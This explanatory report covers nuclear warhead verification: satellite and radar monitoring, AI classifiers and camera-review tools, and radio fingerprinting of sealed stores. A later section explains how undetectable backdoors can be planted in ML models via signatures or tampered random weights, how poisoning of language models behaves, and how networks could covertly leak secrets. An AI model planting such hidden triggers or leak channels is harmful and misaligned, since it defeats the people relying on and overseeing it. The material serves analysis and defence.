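Every warhead check described so far puts inspectors, or equipment they trust, inside some of the host's most secret buildings. Morić and Korda doubt that Russia will accept any regular inspections soon, so in November 2025 they proposed an arrangement that doesn't need them. It would keep New START's limits on launchers and warheads, restart the exchange of data, and use satellites to check the numbers. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) had already examined what remote monitoring could contribute. Morić and Korda add detailed procedures and present the arrangement as a stopgap until inspectors can return.

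### Opening silos for satellites

Arms control treaties since 1972 have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence sources. With cooperative technical means, the host also helps another state's satellites and sensors observe what an agreement limits.

The main precedent is SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited missile launchers and bombers. The US Senate never ratified it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries observed its limits until 1986. Each monitored the other with satellites, intercepted signals and human sources, and avoided concealment that would have interfered with the monitoring. This is good evidence that two hostile governments can keep to limits for years without inspectors, at least when the limited items are as large as missile silos.

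Silos have become even harder to hide since then. Digging one Minuteman silo, about 24 metres deep, produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, analysts outside government found fields with room for 320 new silos in China. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how the builders covered the sites with inflatable domes, partly to hide them from satellites. Hans Kristensen had already spotted similar domes at a training area, and other analysts found the silo fields by looking for more of them.

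Counting silos does not show which ones hold missiles. Under Morić and Korda's scheme, the inspecting country would pick a silo and give the host a time window to open its door for a passing satellite. The host would open the hatches of submarines in port in the same way. The best commercial images at the time of their report showed details about 30 centimetres across, which may not be enough. In one image of open submarine tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or water seals.

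Government satellites produce sharper images than commercial ones. A classified picture that Donald Trump posted in 2019 showed that American satellites could pick out details of 10 centimetres or smaller. But a government that detects cheating this way may not want to publish the images. Commercial images are easier to show to the other side and the public, and they are getting sharper.

A host could also put a cover inside a loaded silo to make it look empty. Morić and Korda suggest painting missiles in distinctive colours, lighting the inside of silos, and placing radar reflectors in the empty ones. The host might instead load a missile when no satellite is overhead, since orbits are predictable. A Sandia report from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 took about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more than once every 12 hours. Even fairly coarse images show the cranes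 and support vehicles, so the satellites would not need to photograph the missile itself. A host could describe the work as maintenance, but a silo field that needed far more maintenance than usual would look suspicious.

Mobile launchers are harder to count. Under New START, the host had an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw Russia use that time to move launchers out. Morić and Korda propose painting each launcher and bomber with a code large enough for satellites to read. A host could paint the same code on two launchers and display them on different days, so an agreement could require several bases to display their launchers at the same time.

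### Counting re-entry vehicles from orbit

To count warheads, the inspecting country would choose a missile at short notice. The host's crew would remove the front section, take off its cover, and leave the cone-shaped re-entry vehicles in the open while a satellite passed. Images taken from several hundred kilometres away would show how many re-entry vehicles there were but little else about them, so Morić and Korda think the host could leave them uncovered.

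This would be weaker than a New START inspection in one respect. Inspectors could keep the front section in view while crews moved it, to make sure nobody removed anything. A satellite is overhead for only minutes, and a host with ten re-entry vehicles on a missile might remove two before the next pass. Choosing the missile late would make this harder, and the host would have to succeed every time.

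Images cannot establish whether a displayed re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead. New START's own counts have the same limitation. It matters little when a treaty only caps the number of warheads, but a great deal when inspectors must verify that warheads have been dismantled.

The parties could avoid the display by assigning every missile of a type a fixed number of warheads. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can each carry three warheads but carry only one. If the rule assigns three to each missile, the country has to count 300 warheads when it has deployed 100. If the rule assigns one, the country could secretly add 200. The higher number is safer for the inspector, but the country would have to give up missiles or accept a limit well above its real deployment.

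### What the United States could tell in January 2025

In January 2025 the US State Department said it was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded New START's limits on any large scale. Russia had suspended the treaty nearly two years earlier, and inspections had stopped in March 2020. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring could detect significant violations, especially extra launchers, even without Russian cooperation.

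The finding supports them on large violations but is much weaker evidence about small ones, such as a few dozen extra warheads under the nose cones of existing missiles. It can't show how often monitoring misses cheating, because if Russia stayed near the limits, there was no large violation to miss. American analysts also started with years of inspection reports and declarations, which will become less useful as Russia replaces and moves its missiles.

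### Radar images and disturbed ground

Clouds and darkness often prevent ordinary photography, so many of these proposals use synthetic aperture radar. A satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes as it moves along its orbit. Software then combines echoes from many positions into one image, as detailed as one from a much longer antenna.

The radar records each echo's strength and its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Phase is very sensitive to distance. If the waves are 3 centimetres long, raising a patch of ground by one millimetre shortens the round trip by two millimetres and changes the phase by 24 degrees.

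Coherent change detection compares the phase in two images that a satellite took from nearly the same position on different dates. The software measures whether the phase changed by a similar amount at neighbouring points. In a simple version, it draws an arrow of length 1 for each point, in the direction of its phase change, and averages the arrows. If four neighbouring points all changed by 10 degrees, the arrows line up and the average has a length of 1. If they changed by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the arrows cancel out and the average is 0. Undisturbed gravel gives a value near 1, and a lorry driving over it lowers the value by moving the stones.

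This can reveal tracks that do not show up in a photograph. Morić and Korda give an example from fields near a military base at Yelnya, where the method detected vehicle tracks made over a few days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The satellite does not have to be overhead when the vehicles move, because the ground is still disturbed on its next pass.

They propose using this method to watch warhead stores. The host would declare its stores and promise not to bring large vehicles in or out without notice. It could cover the access roads with compacted sand, which shows disturbance well, or lay metal chains across them that lorries would shift. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force the host to use heavy equipment, giving satellites more time to detect a removal.

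A change in the ground doesn't reveal what a lorry carried, so a host could hide a warhead convoy among large amounts of ordinary traffic. The agreement would therefore have to restrict all heavy traffic. Smoothing the sand afterwards would not help the host, because smoothing disturbs the sand too. But rain and snow can also alter the ground, and a host might wait for bad weather. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would probably miss the movement of a few weapons, but they expect larger movements to be much harder to hide.

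### Recognising aircraft at Dyagilevo and elsewhere

For bombers, Morić and Korda want software to search radar images continuously and alert operators when they should take a closer look with a sharper optical satellite. They illustrate the idea with images of Dyagilevo air base, southeast of Moscow, that the German satellite TerraSAR-X took in 2020. Software detected changes between the images and found and classified airplanes and helicopters.

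Results from one base illustrate the method but don't show how well it would work elsewhere. In *Change detection for monitoring of man-made objects* (2023), Villamil Lopez, who later helped with the Dyagilevo images, tested software for the same task at five airports. Like the Romanian warhead design, the software used a Siamese network, in this case to compare parts of a radar image with stored examples of each aircraft type. Villamil Lopez scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the software finds every aircraft without false alarms.

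| Aircraft | Training included images from the same airports | Test at an airport left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.998 | 0.936 |
| Type 4 | 0.878 | 0.043 |

The software recognised almost none of the 42 type 4 aircraft at the new airport. They were parked at an angle to the radar that did not appear in the training images. A radar image of an aircraft is mostly a pattern of bright reflections from parts such as the engines and tail, and the pattern can change completely when the aircraft faces another way.

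Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, found a similar problem with several standard networks, using 60 radar images of five airports. The best network averaged about 96% accuracy across four aircraft types and the background when training covered all the airports, but about 79% at an airport left out of training. Snow caused a larger drop, with a network trained without winter images finding only about half of the aircraft of one type in winter images, compared with nearly all in the mixed test.

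Pulella and colleagues suspect that networks sometimes learn shortcuts. Aircraft of one type often use the same parking spaces, so a network can score well by recognising the space instead of the aircraft. A network like that might report a bomber in an empty space, or miss one parked somewhere new.

Cooperation could solve much of this problem. Pulella and colleagues recommend limiting the software to particular aircraft, airports and radar angles, and a treaty could specify all three. The host could also let the inspecting country photograph each bomber type from many directions to provide training images. But the software would still be least reliable when a bomber turned up at an unexpected base, the kind of movement the inspecting country most wants to know about. There are few enough bombers that analysts can check each detection by eye, so the software is more useful for deciding where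 they should look.

A host could leave a dummy in a bomber's usual place to hide that the real aircraft had moved. Comparing radar with optical images would catch crude dummies, and an aircraft that never flew would eventually attract attention. Someone could also falsify the images. Korda lists manipulated satellite images and AI-generated fakes among the growing problems for analysts outside government. Governments could reduce this risk by using their own satellites or buying images of the same base from several companies in different countries.

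### Demonstrations without a treaty

Morić and Korda's procedures need at least an informal agreement, because the inspecting country chooses what to look at. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig consider what a state could do alone. In their approach, which they call demonstrative verification, a state makes a clear public promise, publishes a procedure for showing that it has kept it, and follows the procedure in a way outsiders can check.

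There are partial precedents. France dismantled its plants for making weapons material and invited observers to see the results. In 1991 the United States promised to remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships. The promise included no verification, but Patton and Podvig say anyone can use public US military plans and budgets to confirm that it was kept. They have less confidence in Russia's matching promise because Russian planning is much more secret.

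A state that chooses its own evidence can leave out whatever is inconvenient. To check a promise to keep some missile silos empty, Patton and Podvig propose a cryptographically protected declaration and a public source of random numbers to pick which silos to check. The declaration could use hash commitments, which are short digital fingerprints that fix a record without revealing it. The state would record whether each silo was loaded, add a long secret number to each entry so that nobody could guess the entry from its fingerprint, and publish the fingerprints. A random draw would then select one of the silos the state says are empty. The state would reveal that silo's entry, including the secret number, so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint. It would then open the silo for commercial satellites to observe.

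Suppose a state says that 100 silos are empty but has loaded 20 of them. Five random demonstrations would have about a 68% chance of including at least one loaded silo, and ten about a 90% chance. This only works if the state can't unload a chosen silo between the draw and the satellite pass. The state would have to open the door within hours, and satellites would have to watch the silo until then.

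Patton and Podvig also suggest placing barriers outside warhead stores, along with metal objects that reflect radar strongly. Satellites could then check whether anyone had moved the objects to reach the doors. A state could do this during a crisis, without waiting for negotiations, to show that its stored weapons were staying where they were. This would not prove how many weapons were inside, or that the state had no other store.

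### Software that reviews nuclear inspectors' cameras

Machine review is already used at civilian nuclear sites, where IAEA and regional inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons and use cameras to cover the time between visits. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, refer to hundreds of cameras at facilities worldwide. If 500 cameras each took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 53 million pictures a year, nearly all showing nothing of interest. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a rising workload and tight budgets among the agency's difficulties.

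Ordinary image-recognition programs are of limited use here because they have not been trained to recognise the relevant equipment, and public pictures of it are rare. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes one remedy, a collection of real and computer-generated images of uranium containers. Facilities also differ so much that an event that is unusual at one may be routine at another.

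In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026), Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues therefore train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A large network, already trained on other images, analyses each picture, and a much smaller classifier uses the result to label the picture relevant or irrelevant. Inspectors provide the training labels, but the software reduces their work by choosing the most useful pictures for them to label and applying those labels to similar pictures.

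Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, was introducing the tool at sites across the EU in May 2026. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that the tool cut the number of events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11. The inspectorates tested the tool, and IAEA staff helped write the paper on it. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* says AI is already helping the agency review footage, but doesn't name a system. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) apply more general software to the same job, using large models that can process several kinds of data, such as images and text.

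The fall from 700 events to 11 measures how much work the tool saves. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate to support this. A miss rate is hard to measure because real diversions are extremely rare, so testers have to use staged or routine events. If a tool caught all of 100 test events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 events without a miss to lower that limit to 1%.

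The Joint Research Centre also says that inspectors keep full control over the outcome. They do judge the 11 events, but the software has already excluded the other 689 from close review. Inspectors could also review a random tenth of those. This would soon reveal a model that regularly discarded important events, but it would have only a 10% chance of catching a single diversion among them.

A host that knew how the model worked could make a diversion look like routine maintenance. Inspectors can make this harder by keeping the model secret and combining the footage with seals and radiation readings. The host might also block the camera or replay old footage. Tamper-proof housings and digital signatures on each image help prevent this. It also helps to show the camera something unpredictable, as American visitors did with airline baggage tags at the AVNG demonstration.

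Better software can't help when the host withholds access. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable.

### A radio fingerprint of a closed room

Cameras are much less acceptable inside a warhead store, because the pictures could reveal secrets, and satellites can't see inside one. About 70% of the world's warheads are in storage or otherwise not deployed. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking such a store with radio waves. Barak and Glaser, two of the designers of the Princeton neutron protocol, were on the team.

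One antenna sends out radio waves, which bounce off the walls and everything in the room before reaching a second antenna. The signal that arrives depends on where every object stands. Motors can turn small metal mirrors in the room, and each combination of mirror angles changes the paths of the waves and therefore the signal. Tobisch and colleagues call a combination of angles a challenge and the resulting radio measurement a response.

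A monitoring programme would work like this:

1. Inspectors visit once to install the antennas and mirrors, and the parties seal the room.
2. The inspectors try many random challenges and record the responses, without letting the host learn which challenges are on their list.
3. After they go home, they send the host a challenge from the list. The host turns the mirrors and has to return the response within a short time.
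4. If the response matches the recorded one closely enough, the inspectors accept it and never use that challenge again.

The inspectors also send random challenges that are not on the list. They can't check the responses to these, but the host doesn't know which challenges are on the list. With a challenge arriving every minute or so, the host would have no time to open the room, take something out and return everything else to its original position.

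The list does not have to be very long. Checking one recorded challenge every hour for ten years would use 87,600 challenges. The prototype took about 0.4 seconds for each, so inspectors could record that many in about ten hours.

Tobisch and colleagues built the prototype in a six-metre-long steel container with 20 mirrors and several empty steel drums. It measured the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same challenge stayed much closer together than responses to different challenges, despite changes in temperature and humidity. The system could detect a drum moving by about one millimetre. Moving a drum by 7.5 millimetres altered the response as much as removing it.

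This method does not require trusting the host's equipment or keeping a secret key inside it. To send the right response, the host needs the undisturbed room or a very good imitation of it. The host can't record every response in advance, because even if each mirror has only eight usefully different positions, 20 mirrors give about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take around 15 billion years to measure at the prototype's speed. A full physical simulation would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest such simulations handled when the paper appeared.

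A host could instead train a neural network to predict the responses, then remove the warheads and send the network's predictions in place of real responses. The researchers tried this with up to 1.28 million challenges and responses, which took as long as a week to collect. Their best network could imitate systems with few mirrors, but not those with 16 to 20. Its errors fell steadily as the training data grew, and from this trend the researchers estimated that it would need about 3 million examples for 16 mirrors, or two weeks of measurements, and 11 million for 20 mirrors, or eight weeks.

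Eight weeks is far too short for a treaty that has to last for years. The host operates the equipment and could collect training data throughout the agreement, including from the inspectors' own challenges. More mirrors would help. If the measurement time kept rising at the rate seen between 16 and 20 mirrors, the host would need roughly eight years to collect enough data on a system with 40.

That estimate extrapolates from only two data points and assumes a network no better than the one from 2023. Tobisch and colleagues expect better networks to reduce the data needed by a constant factor. A factor of ten would cut eight years to less than ten months, so inspectors would need a large safety margin and would have to regularly try to break the system with the latest AI. They could also return periodically to rearrange the room, which would make the host's training data useless.

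*Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, from the German research centre CASA, lists the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, among its funders. A real host would still have to be convinced that a radio transmitter was safe near high explosive and that the responses revealed nothing important about the objects in the room. Closed metal containers would help with secrecy, because radio waves reflect off the outside.

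The fingerprint can show that the objects have stayed in place, but not that they are warheads. Inspectors would have to confirm that by another method before the parties sealed the room. Stored warheads also need maintenance, and every time the host opened the room to service one, the inspectors would have to return and record a new list.

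## Whether a rival could trust an AI verifier

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors and no agreed way to check compliance. Trump did not explain why a government should believe the findings of software that a rival had helped to build, and the same question applies to using AI to verify warheads.

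### The offer on biological weapons

The speech surprised diplomats because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of the subject since. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical commentary by a veteran of the treaty meetings, says the passage took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

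In December 2025 American officials held an event in Geneva to explain the idea. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports under the convention, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI might eventually support verification, but described no system for it, and the closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to make sure that an AI verifier worked and that people kept trusting it, but the speakers avoided the question.

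By August 2026 the treaty's members were still negotiating the terms of future talks about verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports, lists only one working paper at the opening of that month's session, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The reports mention no American design for an AI system. But delegates settled almost all the points the future talks might cover. They have one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, to finish a report that every member must accept, and a review conference follows in 2027.

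Supporters valued the offer mostly for political reasons. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepted that AI would not solve the technical problem, because the same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon and an observer cannot immediately tell which. But American interest in the treaty was rare, and even Russia called the proposal "brilliant", so Fluegel urged diplomats to act before the interest faded. The American doubts about binding rules eight months later suggest that the opportunity was small.

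Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes the most practical version, a voluntary one-year pilot. Software would compare countries' annual reports with public budgets, purchases and scientific papers. It might flag, for example, a busy laboratory that had suddenly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each lead, and the country concerned would receive the reasons for it and have time to reply.

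Even this modest system would treat open countries worse than secretive ones. Of the 113 countries that filed annual reports, 74 restricted access to them, so a system trained on public data could use reports from only the other 39. Suppose the software wrongly flags one document in 1,000. A country that publishes 50,000 relevant documents will get about 50 false flags, while one that publishes 500 will probably get none. The right of reply is very important because without it the pilot would encourage governments to publish less.

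### A backdoor that tests cannot find

In a warhead inspection, the inspector's main fear is that someone has trained the network to pass certain fakes. Testing it on thousands of known hoaxes may not reveal this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical test can detect this kind of tampering.

They define a backdoor as follows. A dishonest developer produces a network *h* and a secret key. The network answers 1 for genuine or −1 for fake. Anyone with the key can take any input *x* and make a slightly different input *x*′ for which the answer is reversed:

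*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this network from one that an honest developer would have produced.

If the inspector can only run the network and see its answers, the developer can hide the backdoor with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The developer adds a part to the network that reads the last digits of the input as a signature on the rest, and reverses the answer if the signature is valid. In a spectrum with 1,000 channels, the trigger might be a count of 413 instead of 412 in one channel, 388 instead of 389 in the next, and so on. An inspector could run tests for years without finding an input on which the altered network's answer differs from the original's. Even an inspector who obtained several spectra with valid signatures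 could not make another spectrum with a valid signature.

An inspector who has the network's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and her colleagues also found a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector with full access to the weights and the training data. It applies to a type of network that adds up many cosines, each with randomly chosen weights. The developer uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers.

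An invented example with two inputs and three cosines shows the idea. The weights give how far each cosine turns when an input rises by one unit:

| | Turn per unit of input 1 | Turn per unit of input 2 | Turn if both rise by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cosine B | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cosine C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Adding half a turn to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine, so raising both inputs by one reverses all three cosines and the total score, changing "fake" to "genuine". Anyone could spot this pattern in a table of six numbers. In a network with many inputs and cosines, the weights look like ordinary random numbers, and finding the secret change would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Publishing the random numbers afterwards does not help,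 because they look random too.

The proof for full access covers only these cosine networks and a similar design with one layer of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods can hide a backdoor. The result also assumes that the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve, so a fast way to solve them would remove the guarantee.

With warheads, a cheating host faces the further obstacle of producing the altered input. A channel that averages 400 counts varies by about 20 from one measurement to the next, so nobody can build an object that reliably gives 413. To use a signature backdoor, the host would have to change the data after the detector had recorded it. The cosine backdoor tolerates more noise, but the host would still need an object whose radiation differed from a normal hoax's in exactly the secret way across many channels. The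 danger is therefore greatest where the host controls the equipment, as in the Romanian design, or where the inputs are pictures, because a host could paint a pattern on the roof of a bunker.

Adding random noise to the input before the network processes it can weaken a backdoor for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the inspector knows roughly how large the secret change is. A developer who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change, and too much noise ruins the network's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that signature backdoors can survive a little extra training.

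### What later work rules out

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding falsely labelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this method cannot give the attacker the same protection. The attacker's network has to learn the trigger from labelled examples, and a defender with full access and equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker cannot get around this by choosing a trigger too hard for the defender to learn, because the network would not learn it either.

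Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but both performed at chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result does not cover backdoors that an attacker plants through the random numbers or directly in the weights. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which a host planning to use the trigger will not hand over. But if both sides simulate the training data together, the inspector can read every label and question any that look wrong, such as a ball of lead labeled as genuine. This makes poisoning much easier to prevent than tampering with the random numbers.

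### Leaks through answers, weights and explanations

The host worries that the network will reveal its warhead design, because a score can carry hidden information. Two items that score 0.9731 and 0.9748 both pass, but the inspector could have rigged the network to encode the mass of plutonium in the last two digits. Showing only pass or fail removes most of this risk.

A network could still leak information through the pattern of genuine warheads it rejects, because a few false rejections would not arouse suspicion. Ten rejections among 1,000 inspections can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, enough to encode any 23-digit number. The program would have to keep count of the inspections to send such a message, so the host should insist that the device erase its memory after each one.

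The network's weights can also leak secrets, because a network trained on real warhead spectra stores information about them in its weights. Someone with the weights could start from a random spectrum, adjust it step by step to raise the network's score, and perhaps end up with something close to a real one. Giving the inspector the weights to search for a backdoor is therefore risky for the host, unless the developers train the network only on public models and simulations. Training it that way protects the secrets but may make the network less accurate on real warheads.

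Explaining the network's decisions creates a similar conflict. Software can highlight the parts of an input that most affected the score. On a satellite picture, it might mark the engines and tail that led the network to classify an object as a bomber, and an analyst could check them. On a warhead spectrum, it would reveal to the inspector which energies have peaks. The explanations would also be weak evidence that the network has no backdoor, since a network with one behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

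*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that methods for explaining the inner workings of neural networks are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Treaty measurements, Fujimoto and Benz say, rest on physical quantities that trained experts can check independently. The paper mainly concerns verifying limits on military AI, but the contrast also applies to a network that judges warheads. An expert can repeat a neutron count and get the same number within a known error, whereas repeating a network's calculation gives the same score without showing that the score means what the developer says it means.

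### Ten wrongful accusations in 1,000

Even an unrigged network will make mistakes. If it rejects 1% of genuine warheads, checking 1,000 of them will lead to about ten wrongful accusations. The chance of checking all 1,000 without a wrongful accusation is about 1 in 23,000.

These false alarms can also make cheating harder to notice. If five of the 1,000 items are hoaxes and the network detects 90% of hoaxes, the total number of alarms rises from about ten to 14 or 15. But the number of false alarms normally varies by about three in either direction, so a total of 14 would not look unusual. An inspector who opened one of the rejected items at random would have a little under a one-in-three chance of finding a hoax.

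As with the Chinese scheme, repeating the check reduces only random errors. If the inspector measures every item three times and goes by the majority result, false alarms fall from 10 to about 0.3 in 1,000, and the share of hoaxes missed falls from 10% to about 3%.

Errors that come from the item itself remain when the test is repeated. For example, eight of the ten rejected warheads might belong to an old batch in which more of the plutonium has decayed. If the network's training data included few such warheads, those eight will fail every time. The network might even reject all 1,000 warheads if they have the same unfamiliar container.

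Using a second network has the same limitation. If both networks have an error rate of *p*, the chance that both wrongly reject the same warhead is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always make the same mistakes. With *p* at 1%, an inspector who accuses the host only when both networks reject an item would get these results:

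| Correlation between the networks' errors | Wrongful accusations per 1,000 genuine warheads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |

Even weakly correlated errors make the result about ten times worse than unrelated errors would. Two networks trained on the same simulations will probably share many errors, even if different parties trained them. A different kind of measurement should share fewer, so an item that fails a gamma check should go to a neutron check before anyone alleges cheating.

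### Training the network together

If each side distrusts a network trained by the other, they could train one together. The Chinese scheme of 2025 proposes this, although its training data come from the host's own declaration. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the two sides can generate the random numbers jointly.

In a simple version, each government secretly picks a number and publishes a hash commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, add them, and keep only the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 5 would give 2. As long as one of them picked at random, the other could not steer the result. However, the side that reveals last learns the result first and could refuse to continue if it dislikes the number. The treaty would have to treat a refusal as a violation, or the host could keep restarting the draw until it got numbers that suited it.

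Both sides could then run the training on their own computers and compare the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues worry about the burden of proving that a developer carried out a large training run honestly. This is a smaller problem for warhead checks, because even the eight million weights at the front of Sandia's classifier are few enough for each government to repeat the whole run. Repeating it would be far harder for the large models that researchers propose as auditors in data centres. The programmers would need to make both sides' computers do every calculation in the same order, since adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals.

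The two sides can also commit to a hash of the finished weights and check it before each inspection. Choosing at random among duplicate devices would help show that the hardware runs the agreed program. Together these steps would make it very difficult to tamper with the random numbers or the weights, but they would not prevent bias in the design. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that checking a calculation is much easier than checking the advice of whoever decided what to calculate. If the host's physicists know of a hoax that the simulations leave out, the network may accept that hoax as genuine even though both governments trained it honestly.

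### Each side with its own model

Each government could instead run its own model on the same data. Neither would have to examine the other's software, and either could keep its model secret so that the other could not search it for weaknesses.

This works for satellite images, photographs of seals and camera footage, because both sides can have copies, but not for raw warhead spectra, which the host cannot hand over. The counts from Princeton's bubble detectors fall in between. The method is meant to make them safe to share, but they can still reveal secrets if something goes wrong.

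The parties also have to decide what happens when the models disagree. If both models must raise an alarm before anyone acts, the host can block every accusation by running a model that never raises one. If one alarm is enough, there will be more false alarms. Two models that each wrongly flag 1% of images would together wrongly flag almost 2% if their errors were unrelated. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only makes an analyst look at a picture again, but much less so if each alarm stops work at a dismantlement plant.

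Separate models can share hidden flaws. If both governments build theirs from the same downloaded image-recognition model, any backdoor in it may carry over to both.

### Evidence that a rival can check

A government has much less need to trust a model that only points people to evidence. A long-running suspicion in cryptography shows why.

Secure websites often rely on elliptic curves, equations whose constants everybody has to agree on. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of curves. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that some of their constants came from putting arbitrary numbers, called seeds, through a hash function. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. The hash showed that each curve came from its seed, but the NSA might have tried millions of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only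 it knew about. An inspector has the same reason to distrust random numbers that a host supplies for training the AI.

The NSA employee who reportedly made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves had forgotten the phrase they were supposedly derived from. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for recovering it. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) relayed the argument that finding the phrase would badly damage the theory that the curves were rigged.

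If an AI model proposes a source for the published seeds, nobody has to trust the model or its developer, because anyone can regenerate the seeds from that source and compare them. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a chance match is practically impossible. Even a government that suspects the developer of working with the NSA can run the check on its own computers.

A model that searched for undeclared warheads could work in the same way. It might cite the pages where a reactor's log shows full power for one week in 1987 and the delivery records show no fuel. Analysts on both sides could then read those pages and check whether the records conflict, even if the model had a hidden flaw or a poor track record.

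This approach only works for what the model finds. If it reports nothing, nobody can tell whether the records are clean, the model missed something, or someone trained it to ignore a particular site. Each side would therefore need to run its own search. The documents could also be forgeries, and AI makes forgery easier. The approach also does little to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, because the host has to hide the evidence that would settle the matter.

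### Machine-checked proofs for inspection software

Another way to use AI without trusting it is to have it write mathematical proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof as long as the checker accepts it. AI systems now write long proofs of this kind, and each side could check them with its own copy of the program.

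For an information barrier, the most useful theorem would be that the device reveals nothing except the verdict. If *V* is the verdict and *Out* is everything the device sends to the outside, then for any two items *x* and *y*:

if *V*(*x*) = *V*(*y*), then *Out*(*x*) = *Out*(*y*)

In other words, two warheads that both pass must produce exactly the same output, however different their spectra are. A proof of this would rule out hidden digits in a score and, if *Out* includes the time the answer takes, a signal in the timing. Other proofs could show that the program erases its data and compares the result with the agreed threshold. Human programmers have found such proofs slow and expensive to produce, so AI could help a lot with writing them.

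Proving that a network rejects every hoax is much harder, because it requires first defining "every hoax" mathematically. A developer could try to prove something narrower, that no small change to a particular hoax's spectrum can turn a rejection into a pass. Such a proof would rule out a backdoor near that spectrum. But an efficient program that could prove this for clean networks would also detect backdoors, since it would fail on networks that had one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no efficient detector exists for the types of network their theorem covers, so even an honest developer could not count on getting a proof. The parties would have to choose a simpler network, or a plain threshold, that makes proofs possible.

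A proof also does not cover a device that runs a different program or a detector rigged to send false counts. The sides would still have to examine the hardware and agree that the theorem describes what they want.

### Who should decide

Specialists on AI and nuclear weapons generally want people to keep control, though most are concerned with decisions to use weapons rather than with verification. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warn of false alarms, missed threats, corrupted training data and decisions that nobody can explain. They note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on. Verification is also short of training data, since almost no warhead spectra are public.

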